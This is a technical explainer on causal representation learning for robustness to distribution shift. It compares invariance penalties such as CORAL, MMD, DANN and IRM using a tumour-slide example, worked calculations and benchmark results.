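# Causal representation methods for robustness to distribution shift: assumptions and evidence

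## Predicting in new domains: the terms needed

Causal representation methods for robustness to distribution shift train a machine-learning model to keep working on data from sources absent from its training data, such as another hospital, camera or population. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. The methods use assumptions about what causes what in the data to determine which information the model should discard before it predicts. Many of them consist mainly of adding to the training objective a penalty that grows when the model's internal description of its inputs differs between sources. Experiments are needed to tell whether such a penalty beats plain training, and the answer depends on the kind of shift.

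### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

Pathologists look for the spread of breast cancer in stained sections of lymph nodes, and a model can learn part of this work from labelled slides. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes this task. The input X is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels from a slide, and the label Y records whether the patch contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, with tumour and normal patches in equal numbers throughout. The model trains on patches from some of the hospitals and is tested on patches from a different one. Hospitals can differ in their patients, stains and scanners, but earlier studies of similar data suggest that staining accounts for most of the variation.

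Each hospital here is a domain, a source of data with its own distribution $P_d(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. Domain generalization means training on several domains and predicting in one that was absent from training. Domain adaptation is easier in that the learner also has unlabelled data from the target domain, here slides from the new hospital without a pathologist's verdict. Two of the best-known penalties below come from work on adaptation, where the learner can compare the training data with the target directly. In domain generalization, the learner can only compare the training domains with each other and assume that what they share will also hold in the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) call such assumptions untestable in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

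The baseline throughout is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average training error and nothing else. It helps to split the model in two. An encoder $\phi$ turns the input into a vector $Z=\phi(X)$, the representation, and a classifier $w$ predicts the label from Z. With K training domains and a loss function $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, ERM solves

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}R_d(\phi,w),\qquad R_d(\phi,w)=\mathbb{E}_{P_d}\big[\ell(w(\phi(X)),Y)\big],$$

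with averages over training examples in place of the expectations.

ERM uses whatever lowers this error. Suppose one training hospital used a darker stain on most of its tumour slides. Darkness then helps to predict tumour in the training data, so the encoder is likely to keep it. But a classifier that relies on darkness will make errors in a hospital where dark stain and tumour are unrelated. Darkness is here a spurious feature, meaning one whose association with the label changes from domain to domain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, describe a real case in which a classifier of skin lesions learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions.

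### What can change between domains

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and shifts are commonly named after the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label, $P(Y\mid X)$, does not. For example, the new hospital might see more of a rare tissue type that a pathologist would read the same way everywhere. A sufficiently flexible model would need no penalty here if it had enough training data covering the new inputs, since ERM already estimates the right rule.

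Under label shift, the class proportions $P(Y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. This changes the best prediction too. Suppose a cell pattern appears in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones. In a hospital where half of all patches contain tumour, a patch with the pattern has an 80% chance of being tumour. In a second hospital, where only a tenth do, Bayes' rule gives $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or about 31%. A classifier calibrated in the first hospital will therefore raise too many alarms in the second.

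In the dark stain example, unlike in label shift, the association between a feature and the label changes within the classes, with dark tumour patches common in one hospital and rare in another. Zhang and colleagues use the term concept shift for any change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which includes both cases. The difference between the two matters when choosing a penalty, because one that suits the stain problem can do harm when only the class proportions differ.

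### How to read an arrow from domain to feature

A causal graph is a diagram with variables as nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the slides, let C stand for the structure of the tissue, S for the stain and D for the hospital. A plausible graph has arrows from C and S to the image X, from C to the label Y, and from D to S. Behind the graph stand structural equations, one per variable, which say how nature or people produce its value:

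$$S:=g(D,U_S),\qquad X:=h(C,S,U_X),\qquad Y:=m(C,U_Y).$$

The U terms stand for all causes the graph leaves out. The sign := means that the right side produces the left side, and that intervening to change the left side would not alter the right.

An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. A technician who re-stains a slide replaces the first equation with "S := dark". This changes the image but not the tissue, so the correct label stays the same. A dark stain may therefore help predict tumour in a hospital where the two go together, even though darkening a slide never makes tumour more likely. The arrow from D to S is likewise a causal claim that if the same tissue had gone to a different hospital, its stain would have followed a different distribution. The missing arrow from D to C means that the hospitals receive comparable tissue, which is false if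 one of them specializes in advanced cancers.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the mechanisms that produce the image and the label stay fixed across domains, and only the joint distribution of core factors (here C) and non-core factors (here S) varies. *Domain Generalization*, a survey of causal approaches by Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), similarly treats a domain shift as an intervention on the non-causal features. If this is right, a good representation keeps C and drops S. Because C and S are not observed directly, the methods use a statistical property that a representation without S would have, and penalize representations that lack it.

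### Prediction loss plus a penalty

The general form is

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}R_d(\phi,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),$$

where $\Omega$ measures some difference between domains in the distribution of Z, and the number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much prediction error the model may trade for a smaller difference. With $\lambda=0$ this is ERM.

**CORAL** (correlation alignment) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate of Z varies and how the coordinates vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, defined the penalty for two domains with covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ and a representation of dimension $m$ as

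$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4m^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For K training domains, Noguchi and Shirakawa (2023), in *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*, write it as $\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2$, without the factor $1/4m^2$.

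A small case can be worked by hand. Let Z have two coordinates, and let hospital A supply three patches with representations (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), hospital B three with (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). Both hospitals have the mean (2,2). The deviations from it in A are (−1,−1), (0,0) and (1,1), so with the usual division by $n-1=2$,

$$C_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_A-C_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

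The squared entries sum to 8, so the CORAL penalty is $8/(4\cdot 2^2)=0.5$. The means and variances of A and B are equal, and the penalty is nonzero because the two coordinates rise together in A and move in opposite directions in B. On the same six points, the formula of Noguchi and Shirakawa gives $(8+8)/4=4$, so a value of $\lambda$ from one implementation cannot be interpreted in another without checking the scaling.

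Adding 10 to every coordinate in hospital A changes neither its covariance nor the penalty, although the first coordinate alone would then be enough to tell the hospitals apart. For this reason, the version of CORAL that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested matches means as well as covariances. It still does not detect differences beyond the second moments. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limitation.

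**MMD** (maximum mean discrepancy) can catch those as well. It relies on a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, and compares similarity within domains to similarity across them:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)],$$

with $z,z'$ drawn independently from P and $u,u'$ from Q. If the domains coincide, the terms cancel. The choice of kernel decides what counts as a difference. The plain product $z\cdot z'$ yields the squared distance between the means, which is zero for the six points above. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2)$ yields about 0.33 on them, when one averages over all pairs and counts each point's pairing with itself. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CORAL sits between these cases: Sun and Saenko note its likeness to MMD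 with a polynomial kernel. With the kernel $(z\cdot z')^2$ and equal means, the two agree up to a constant.

These penalties are useful only when combined with a prediction loss. As Sun and Saenko point out, an encoder that maps every patch to the same point makes both CORAL and MMD zero but predicts nothing. They set $\lambda$ so that the prediction loss and the penalty were about equal at the end of training. In their 2016 experiments on Office, an adaptation benchmark with 31 kinds of office objects, this raised average accuracy on the target from 70.1% to 72.1%.

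### Training against a domain classifier

Instead of fixing a distance in advance, one can train a second classifier $c$ to guess the domain from Z, and train the encoder to defeat it. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced this scheme, known as DANN, for one labelled source and one unlabelled target. With K labelled training domains the objective becomes

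$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{P_d}\big[\ell(w(Z),Y)-\lambda\,\ell(c(Z),d)\big].$$

The domain loss enters with a minus sign, so the inner maximization makes the domain classifier $c$ as accurate as possible, and the outer minimization favors features on which even the best $c$ does badly. With logarithmic loss and two equally weighted domains, the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for a classifier that can only guess and zero for a perfect one. Ganin and colleagues train all the parts at once with a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes Z unchanged to the domain classifier but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back, so a step that would have made the domains easier to distinguish makes them harder to distinguish.

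The justification for aligning features across domains, as DANN does, is a bound from learning theory. Up to terms that shrink with sample size, the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a measure of how well a classifier can separate the two domains, plus a remainder. The remainder is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen kind could reach on both domains. DANN tries to reduce only the first two quantities. If the label depends on the features in incompatible ways in the two domains, the remainder is large, and alignment does not guarantee low error on the target.

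CORAL, MMD and DANN, as described so far, all perform marginal alignment, which means they push the overall distribution of Z to be the same in every domain. This is a weakness under label shift. Suppose Z is a perfect tumour detector, equal to 1 for tumour and 0 otherwise, and half the patches in one hospital and a tenth in another contain tumour. The variance of Z is 0.25 in the first hospital and 0.09 in the second, so CORAL penalizes the ideal representation.

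Class-conditional alignment compares tumour patches only with tumour patches and normal ones only with normal ones. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, built the adversarial version, CDANN, after observing that earlier methods aligned the marginal distribution on the assumption that $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable. Its core is a separate domain classifier $c_y$ for each class $y$:

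$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \max_{\{c_y\}}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{P_d}\big[\ell(w(Z),Y)-\lambda\,\ell(c_Y(Z),d)\big].$$

The full method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, adds a domain classifier that covers all classes together, reweighted so that each class counts equally in every domain. The perfect detector now incurs no penalty. The drawback is that each comparison uses a smaller sample, and changing class proportions remain a problem for prediction itself. According to *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018), a class-conditionally invariant representation guarantees a stable joint distribution of representation and label only if $P(Y)$ is the same in the training and test domains.

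### Who chooses lambda, and on what data

The weight $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, like the learning rate. In ordinary machine learning, one tries several values and keeps the one that performs best on held-out data. In domain generalization, no held-out data from the test domain are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing hyperparameters is therefore incomplete, and they compare three such rules.

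- Training-domain selection sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that training and test domains are similar.
- Leave-one-domain-out selection trains with each training domain held out in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them with the best setting. It assumes that training and test domains are draws from one common population of domains.
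- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. A real user would not have them, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count it as a valid benchmark method. They limited it to 20 settings per algorithm and did not let it choose when to stop training.

Their 2020 results on Colored MNIST show how much this matters. The dataset consists of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that the association between colour and class differs between domains. The table gives mean accuracy on the unseen domain, in per cent. IRM (invariant risk minimization) is a related method for finding a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain.

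| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 29.0 | 58.3 |
| CDANN | 51.9 | 31.1 | 62.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

The six methods perform about equally with training-domain selection. With oracle selection, IRM outperforms ERM by almost 12 points and MMD outperforms ERM by 5. A likely reason is that held-out data from the training domains have the same link between colour and class as the training data. A model that ignores colour scores worse on these data, so training-domain selection discards it even if the search produces one.

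Leave-one-domain-out selection cannot distinguish good values of $\lambda$ from bad ones for CORAL or MMD on Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one reserved for the final test and another held out for selection, only one remains for training, so a penalty on differences between domains is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$. Some of the spread in the middle column is also probably noise, since the standard errors for DANN and CDANN are around 8 points. A claim that a penalty "beats ERM" therefore means little unless we know which rule chose the settings for both methods.

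### Invariance is weaker than identification

The term "causal representation learning" is also used more strictly, for methods that aim to recover the latent causal variables themselves. For the slides, such an encoder would have one coordinate for the stain and others for separate properties of the tissue, and the method might also recover the causal arrows between them. The central question is identifiability, which is whether the data and the assumptions determine the true variables, at least up to their order and scale. Sheth and colleagues survey methods that try to disentangle latent factors in this way. Some assume that the factors do not influence one another, and some use auxiliary variables as extra evidence.

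Invariance penalties impose a much weaker condition. If Z is independent of the domain, so is every function of Z, so the penalty stays at zero when the coordinates of Z are rotated, mixed or dropped. It therefore cannot favour the true causal variables over a scrambled version of them. An encoder can also produce the same distribution of Z in every domain while encoding the same tissue differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguish *domain-invariant* representations, whose distribution is the same in every domain, from *causal-invariant* features, which stay the same for a given input when only its non-core factors change. Suppose that an encoder outputs 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue under the stains of the training hospitals, and the reverse under the stain of a new one. If the classes are balanced, Z has the same distribution in every hospital, but every prediction in the new hospital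 is wrong.

CausIRL and CAD, the two families covered in most detail below, are invariance-penalty methods. Their causal content is the argument for penalizing one kind of dependence on the domain but not another.

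## Which independence the causal graph implies

An invariance penalty is useful only if a good representation can escape it. If the true causes of the label violate the condition that a penalty enforces, training with a large $\lambda$ pushes the encoder away from those causes. Most penalties in this field aim at one of three conditions, where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence and the bar for "given":

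$$Z\perp D,\qquad Z\perp D\mid Y,\qquad Y\perp D\mid Z.$$

CORAL, MMD and DANN aim for the marginal condition, $Z\perp D$, and CDANN aims for the class-conditional condition, $Z\perp D\mid Y$. IRM tries to enforce the invariant-prediction condition, $Y\perp D\mid Z$. This condition requires a given value of $Z$ to have the same label probabilities in every domain, but it allows the distribution of $Z$ to differ between domains.

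### Finding the paths between domain and cause

A causal graph implies independences through a rule called d-separation. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain $a\to b\to c$ or a fork $a\leftarrow b\to c$, conditioning on $b$ blocks the path. In a collider $a\to b\leftarrow c$, the path is already blocked, and conditioning on $b$ opens it.

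In the tumour-slide graph, the only path from the hospital D to the tissue C is $D\to S\to X\leftarrow C$. The collider at the image X blocks this path, so C is independent of D. The table shows whether the ideal representation, $Z=C$, meets each of the three conditions in this graph and three variants. Each graph also contains the arrows $D\to S$ and $C\to X\leftarrow S$.

| What differs between hospitals besides the stain | Further arrows | $C\perp D$ | $C\perp D\mid Y$ | $Y\perp D\mid C$ |
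|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $C\to Y$ | yes | yes | yes |
| The mix of tissue | $D\to C\to Y$ | no | no | yes |
| How common the disease is, where disease causes the tissue features | $D\to Y\to C$ | no | yes | no |
| How strictly pathologists label | $D\to Y\leftarrow C$ | yes | no | no |

A "no" means that the graph does not guarantee the independence, though it may still hold for particular parameter values. In the last row, Y is a collider. Suppose the hospitals receive the same mix of tissue, but pathologists at one of them label more borderline tissue as tumour. That hospital's "tumour" patches then include more borderline cases, so C looks unstable when the hospitals are compared within classes, even though its overall distribution is the same.

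If only the stain differs, C incurs none of the three penalties. In each of the other graphs, C passes exactly one test, and that test is different for each graph. Zhang and colleagues prove the positive entries in the first and third rows for any encoder that depends only on the core factors. They add that no single predictor can be optimal in every domain in the third row, whatever the penalty, because of the label shift.

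### Counterfactual invariance

One can also start from the feature that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a nuisance attribute, here S, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers will find it helpful. Let $X(s)$ be the review that would have been written had S taken the value $s$, with all else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to S if

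$$f(X(s))=f(X(s'))\quad\text{for all } s,s'.$$

Nobody observes both versions of the same review, so we cannot verify from ordinary data that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead derive an independence condition that every such predictor must satisfy and that can be checked in data we can collect. The condition depends on the direction of causation.

When the task is to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading it. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is an anti-causal task, because the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. In the anti-causal graph, a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies $f(X)\perp S\mid Y$. In the causal direction, the implied independence depends on why S and Y are associated. If they have a common cause, as when people who review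 books are both more upbeat in their reviews and freer with helpful votes, the predictor satisfies $f(X)\perp S$. If the association comes from selection, meaning that a case enters the data only if some condition on Y and S holds, the predictor satisfies $f(X)\perp S\mid Y$, provided the association is purely spurious. This proviso means that, given S and the part of the text S does not affect, the rest of the text provides no further information about Y.

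In the common-cause case, the label is a collider between the text and the unobserved cause, as in the example of the strict and lenient pathologists.

Veitch and colleagues call the marginal and class-conditional conditions generally incompatible, and for domains and a binary label the reason takes one line. Let $p_d$ be the share of positives in domain $d$, and suppose that Z has the same distribution within each class everywhere. Then

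$$P_A(Z)-P_B(Z)=(p_A-p_B)\,\big[P(Z\mid Y=1)-P(Z\mid Y=0)\big].$$

If the shares differ, the left side can be zero only if Z has the same distribution in both classes, in which case Z contains no information about the label. Adding both penalties as a precaution is therefore a poor choice.

Their theory also shows that, among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest risk (expected loss) in training has the lowest risk in a new domain. This guarantee requires that the causal graph and $P(Y)$ stay the same and that only the distribution of the common cause or the selection rule changes. In the causal direction, the association must also be purely spurious, and if there is a common cause, its effect on Y must add to that of the text. Otherwise the relationship between the text and the label could differ between domains.

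Counterfactual invariance can reduce accuracy even where it is attainable. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and longer reviews may be more helpful. Length then helps predict helpfulness in every domain, but a predictor invariant to sentiment cannot use it. The independence implied by the causal graph is also weaker than counterfactual invariance, much as domain invariance is weaker than causal invariance. A predictor can satisfy this independence even if its output changes when someone edits a review's sentiment.

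S is also distinct from the domain. Veitch and colleagues train on one domain, in which every value of S occurs. To connect the two settings, they add a domain variable D that influences the common cause of Y and S. In the anti-causal graph, the part of the text that S does not affect is then independent of D given Y. This condition has the same form as the one for S, a match they call "essentially a coincidence". Review quality may well differ between websites, and a predictor does not need to be counterfactually invariant to the website.

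### When the label has no causes in the input

Common causal advice is to predict the label only from its causes. This leaves nothing to predict from if the label causes everything in the input, as a disease may cause all the visible changes in a scan. Jiang and Veitch (2022) study this case in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*. They assume that an unobserved common cause U affects both the label and S, and that only the distribution of U differs between domains. This allows far fewer shifts than the usual assumption that anything except the label's own mechanism may change, but it lets an invariant predictor use effects of the label that S does not influence.

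Unlike Veitch and colleagues, Jiang and Veitch do not need to observe S, or even to know what it is. They train a stable part $g(X)$ and an unstable part $h(X)$ together, so that the combination

$$f_d(X)=g(X)+M_d\,h(X)$$

predicts well in each domain $d$ with a linear map $M_d$ of its own. Their graph implies $g(X)\perp h(X)\mid Y$, and a penalty enforces a weaker version of this. The derivation assumes that the stable part of the input does not cause the unstable part, as when one can change the object in a photograph without changing the background.

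If $P(Y)$ is the same in every domain, the guarantee of Veitch and colleagues carries over. If it changes, Jiang and Veitch still expect invariance to help, because it removes features that vary between domains, but they support this with experiments instead of a theorem. They also expect $g$ to perform worse than the best predictor for any given domain, since $S$ may be highly informative there. The purpose of $h$ is to recover that information from a few labelled examples in the new domain.

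### Why no fixed penalty suits every graph

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) turn these observations into a general result. They look for the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every distribution of a family. Within a family, the distribution of the label given its causes, $P(Y\mid C)$, stays fixed while the association between the label and some recorded attributes changes. They distinguish four kinds of attribute and work out which condition C satisfies when C does not vary with the domain.

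| Relation of attribute S to label Y | $C\perp S$ | $C\perp S\mid Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, such as slide staining | valid | valid |
| Causal: Y causes S | not valid | valid |
| Confounded: Y and S have a common cause | valid | not valid |
| Selected: inclusion in the data depends on both | not valid | valid |

Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor that violates a valid condition has higher risk on some distribution in the family than on others. They also prove that no single condition on C, the attributes and the label is valid for all graphs of the type they study, even with one attribute. Any method with a fixed condition will therefore fail on some dataset. This worst-case result does not show how common such datasets are, so a fixed penalty could still do well on most of the problems a given user meets.

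Kaur and colleagues give a test for choosing the condition from data. It works if all attributes are recorded, all those associated with the label are of one kind, and the distribution of C is the same in every domain. If Y is independent of the domain given the attributes, they are of the selected kind. If not, they are causal when X is independent of the domain given the attributes and Y, and confounded otherwise. If C varies between domains, the data no longer distinguish these cases, and a person has to specify the kind of attribute. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is easier than drawing a full graph, since one often knows how an attribute came to be associated with the label.

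A valid penalty can still fail, because a condition that accepts C may also accept the spurious feature. In Colored MNIST (Arjovsky et al., 2019), colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Label noise limits a classifier that uses only the digit's shape to 75% accuracy. The classes are balanced, so about half the images in each domain have each colour, and colour is independent of the domain. Marginal alignment therefore accepts colour alone as readily as shape alone. It rejects a representation that keeps both, because the two agree more often in one domain than in the other. Training with a strong marginal penalty thus favours an encoder that drops shape and keeps colour, which predicts the label better in the training domains. Within a class, the share of each colour differs between domains, so class-conditional alignment rejects colour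 and accepts shape.

### When the class proportions differ

A numerical example shows how much harm the wrong condition can do. Suppose tumour patches make up 80% of the data in hospital A and 20% in hospital B, and a perfect classifier exists.

Under exact marginal alignment, any classifier on Z labels the same share $q$ of patches as tumour in both hospitals. In A its error rate is at least $|0.8-q|$, because a classifier that flags too few or too many patches must be wrong on at least the difference. In B it is at least $|q-0.2|$. Therefore

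$$\text{err}_A+\text{err}_B\ \ge\ |0.8-q|+|q-0.2|\ \ge\ 0.6.$$

The average error over the two hospitals is at least 30%, even though the task is perfectly solvable. With $q=0.5$, the classifier at best misses 30 of the 80 tumour patches in every hundred patches from A, and flags all 20 tumour patches and 30 normal ones in every hundred from B. To achieve even this, the encoder must distinguish the hospitals and represent some tumours in A as normal tissue and some normal tissue in B as tumour.

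The perfect representation, $Z=Y$, by contrast, satisfies class-conditional alignment. If both kinds of alignment hold, $Z$ contains no information about the label, as shown above, and the two error rates sum to 1.

Zhao and colleagues (2019) proved a general lower bound of this kind for domain adaptation. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, restate it in a form that covers several distances $\delta$ between distributions:

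$$\delta\big(P_A(Y),P_B(Y)\big)\ \le\ \delta\big(P_A(Z),P_B(Z)\big)+\text{loss}_A+\text{loss}_B.$$

If $\delta$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and the loss is the error rate, then the left side is 0.6. Exact alignment makes the first term on the right zero, which gives the result above. If alignment is only partial and the distributions of Z still differ by 0.2, the errors sum to at least 0.4. Vuong and colleagues apply the bound to pairs of training domains, where it implies that a strong marginal penalty raises the training loss itself.

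### When the mix of causes differs

Alignment can be unsafe even when class proportions are equal. Suppose C grades tissue as 0 (clearly normal), 1 (borderline) or 2 (clearly tumour), and the probability of the label "tumour" for these grades is 0, 0.5 and 1 in every hospital. Hospital B sees more borderline tissue.

| | $C=0$ | $C=1$ | $C=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1\mid C)$, both hospitals | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
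| $P(C)$ in A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $P(C)$ in B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $P(C\mid Y=1)$ in A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $P(C\mid Y=1)$ in B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Half the patches in each hospital are tumour, so Zhao and colleagues' bound does not indicate a problem. Marginal alignment still rules out $Z=C$, because the distribution of C differs between the hospitals. The variance of C is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, which CORAL would detect. Class-conditional alignment also rules out $Z=C$, because 50% of tumour patches are borderline in A and 80% in B, even though the rule that links tissue to label is the same in both.

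Merging grades does not help either. An encoder that outputs a fixed value for each grade can satisfy either condition exactly only by giving all three grades the same value. A randomizing encoder could satisfy the marginal condition by outputting 0 for normal tissue, 2 for clear tumour, and 0 or 2 with equal probability for borderline tissue. This would not lower accuracy, since the two labels are equally likely for borderline tissue, but the classifier could no longer distinguish uncertain cases from certain ones. Under the class-conditional condition, even a randomizing encoder retains no useful information.

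This is the graph with an arrow from D to C, where only the invariant-prediction condition holds. When the hospitals also record the stain, Kaur and colleagues suggest comparing differently stained patches within the same hospital, and within the same class too if the label influences the stain. The difference in tissue between hospitals then no longer affects the comparison. This comparison is not possible if the dataset records only the hospital.

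### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM to enforce the invariant-prediction condition. It requires a single classifier $w$ on top of the encoder to be the best possible one in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}R_d(\phi,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(\phi,w')\ \text{ for every } d.$$

With logarithmic loss and a flexible classifier, the best $w$ for domain $d$ outputs $P_d(Y\mid Z)$. One classifier can be best in every domain only if these probabilities agree for all values of $Z$ that the domains share. The tissue grade meets this condition, since the best outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1 in both hospitals. Colour in Colored MNIST does not, because the best output for a given colour differs between the training domains.

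The condition $Y\perp D\mid Z$ constrains the encoder only where domains share values of Z. If every slide shows which hospital it came from, an encoder that keeps the whole image also keeps the hospital's identity. The hospital D is then a function of Z, and the condition holds trivially. IRM therefore has a trivial solution in which the encoder discards nothing, whereas the trivial solution for alignment penalties is to discard everything.

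Finding the best classifier in each domain at every training step would be slow, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to $w$ at that point. For squared loss, the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Z(Z-Y)]=0$ in every domain. This is one equation per domain, whereas the full condition must hold for every value of $Z$.

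Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed that even in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 can miss the invariance that motivated the method and generalize worse than ERM. They also found that IRM can select a suboptimal predictor among the invariant ones, and that it is fragile when invariance is estimated from finite samples.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) showed that, in a linear model with Gaussian features, IRM needs more training domains than the spurious features have dimensions. Otherwise, some representation that uses spurious features meets IRM's constraint and has lower training risk than the truly invariant one. A case with two domains and two spurious features shows why. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each feature equal a multiple of the label plus independent noise of variance 1.

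| Multiple of the label in | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness $S_1$ | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sharpness $S_2$ | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum $S_1+S_2$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Each feature alone is visibly unstable between A and B, but their sum has the same distribution in both hospitals, overall and within each class, and predicts the label equally well in both. The sum therefore passes all three conditions, yet its association with the label reverses in the new hospital. If the new hospital had been among the training domains, no weighted sum of the two features would have passed. In a deep network, nobody knows how many unstable dimensions there are, and benchmarks often have only three or four domains. For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a predictor can come very close to satisfying the IRMv1 penalty and still behave like ERM on domains far from the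 training data.

Kaur and colleagues group V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) with IRM, but it imposes a different requirement by penalizing differences between the domains' training risks. In the tissue example, the best possible error is 25% in A and 40% in B because B has more borderline cases, so V-REx penalizes the correct predictor. Zhang and colleagues derive equal risks only for the case where the core factors do not vary with the domain.

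### What must hold for any method to generalize

Vuong and colleagues study the conditions that every successful method must meet when there are few training domains. They call a predictor successful if it is optimal in every domain, seen or unseen. They assume that there is unlimited data from each training domain, that the input determines the causal factors well enough to fix the label probabilities, and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors. The support-matching theorem behind CAD, discussed below, also concerns which values the domains cover.

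Under these assumptions, they identify two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal in every training domain, and the representation must keep all the information the input contains about the causal factors, though it may keep other information too. A representation can support a classifier that succeeds everywhere if and only if it meets the second condition.

Neither condition is sufficient. The predictor must also ignore the spurious factors, be trained on domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, or remain optimal under every transformation of the data that preserves the causal factors. With few domains, nobody can check whether any of these holds. On this account, a penalty narrows the set of predictors that fit the training domains. This raises the chance of picking a good predictor unless the penalty excludes all the good ones. Marginal alignment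 can exclude them when class proportions differ between domains. So can a penalty on the total information in Z, because the smallest representation that fits the training domains may rely on a simple shortcut.

To avoid the conflict, Vuong and colleagues align representations only within groups of inputs for which the model predicts the same label probabilities. In the tissue example, their method compares borderline patches only with other borderline patches, and accepts C. But if the model's predictions depend on the stain, the groups do too. Vuong and colleagues also report that the method beats all baselines on every dataset, but in their own results on VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four sources, it scores 76.4% and DANN scores 78.6%.

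The definition of success excludes some of the cases that motivated the field. In Colored MNIST the label is noisy and colour follows the noisy label, so colour contains information about the label that shape does not. The best predictor uses colour differently in each domain, so no single predictor is optimal in all of them. Vuong and colleagues assume that the causal factors contain all the information in the input about the label. Jiang and Veitch assume that they do not, and accept that an invariant predictor loses some accuracy in each domain.

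### Methods that do not ask for the graph

Because the penalty depends on the causal graph, one option when the graph is unknown is to use the training data to choose the penalty. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose SaCRL, which measures how far the current representation violates each of the three conditions and combines the measures into one penalty, with most of the weight on the condition closest to holding. They argue that a predictive representation can satisfy the condition that matches the true graph, while the other two would force it to discard predictive information.

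SaCRL replaces knowledge of the graph with other assumptions. The true graph must be one of three canonical graphs, one for each independence condition, and the domain must act through unobserved common causes without directly altering the link between input and label. The domains must also differ enough in $P(X)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ to tell the graphs apart. Measuring the two conditional independences requires additive noise.

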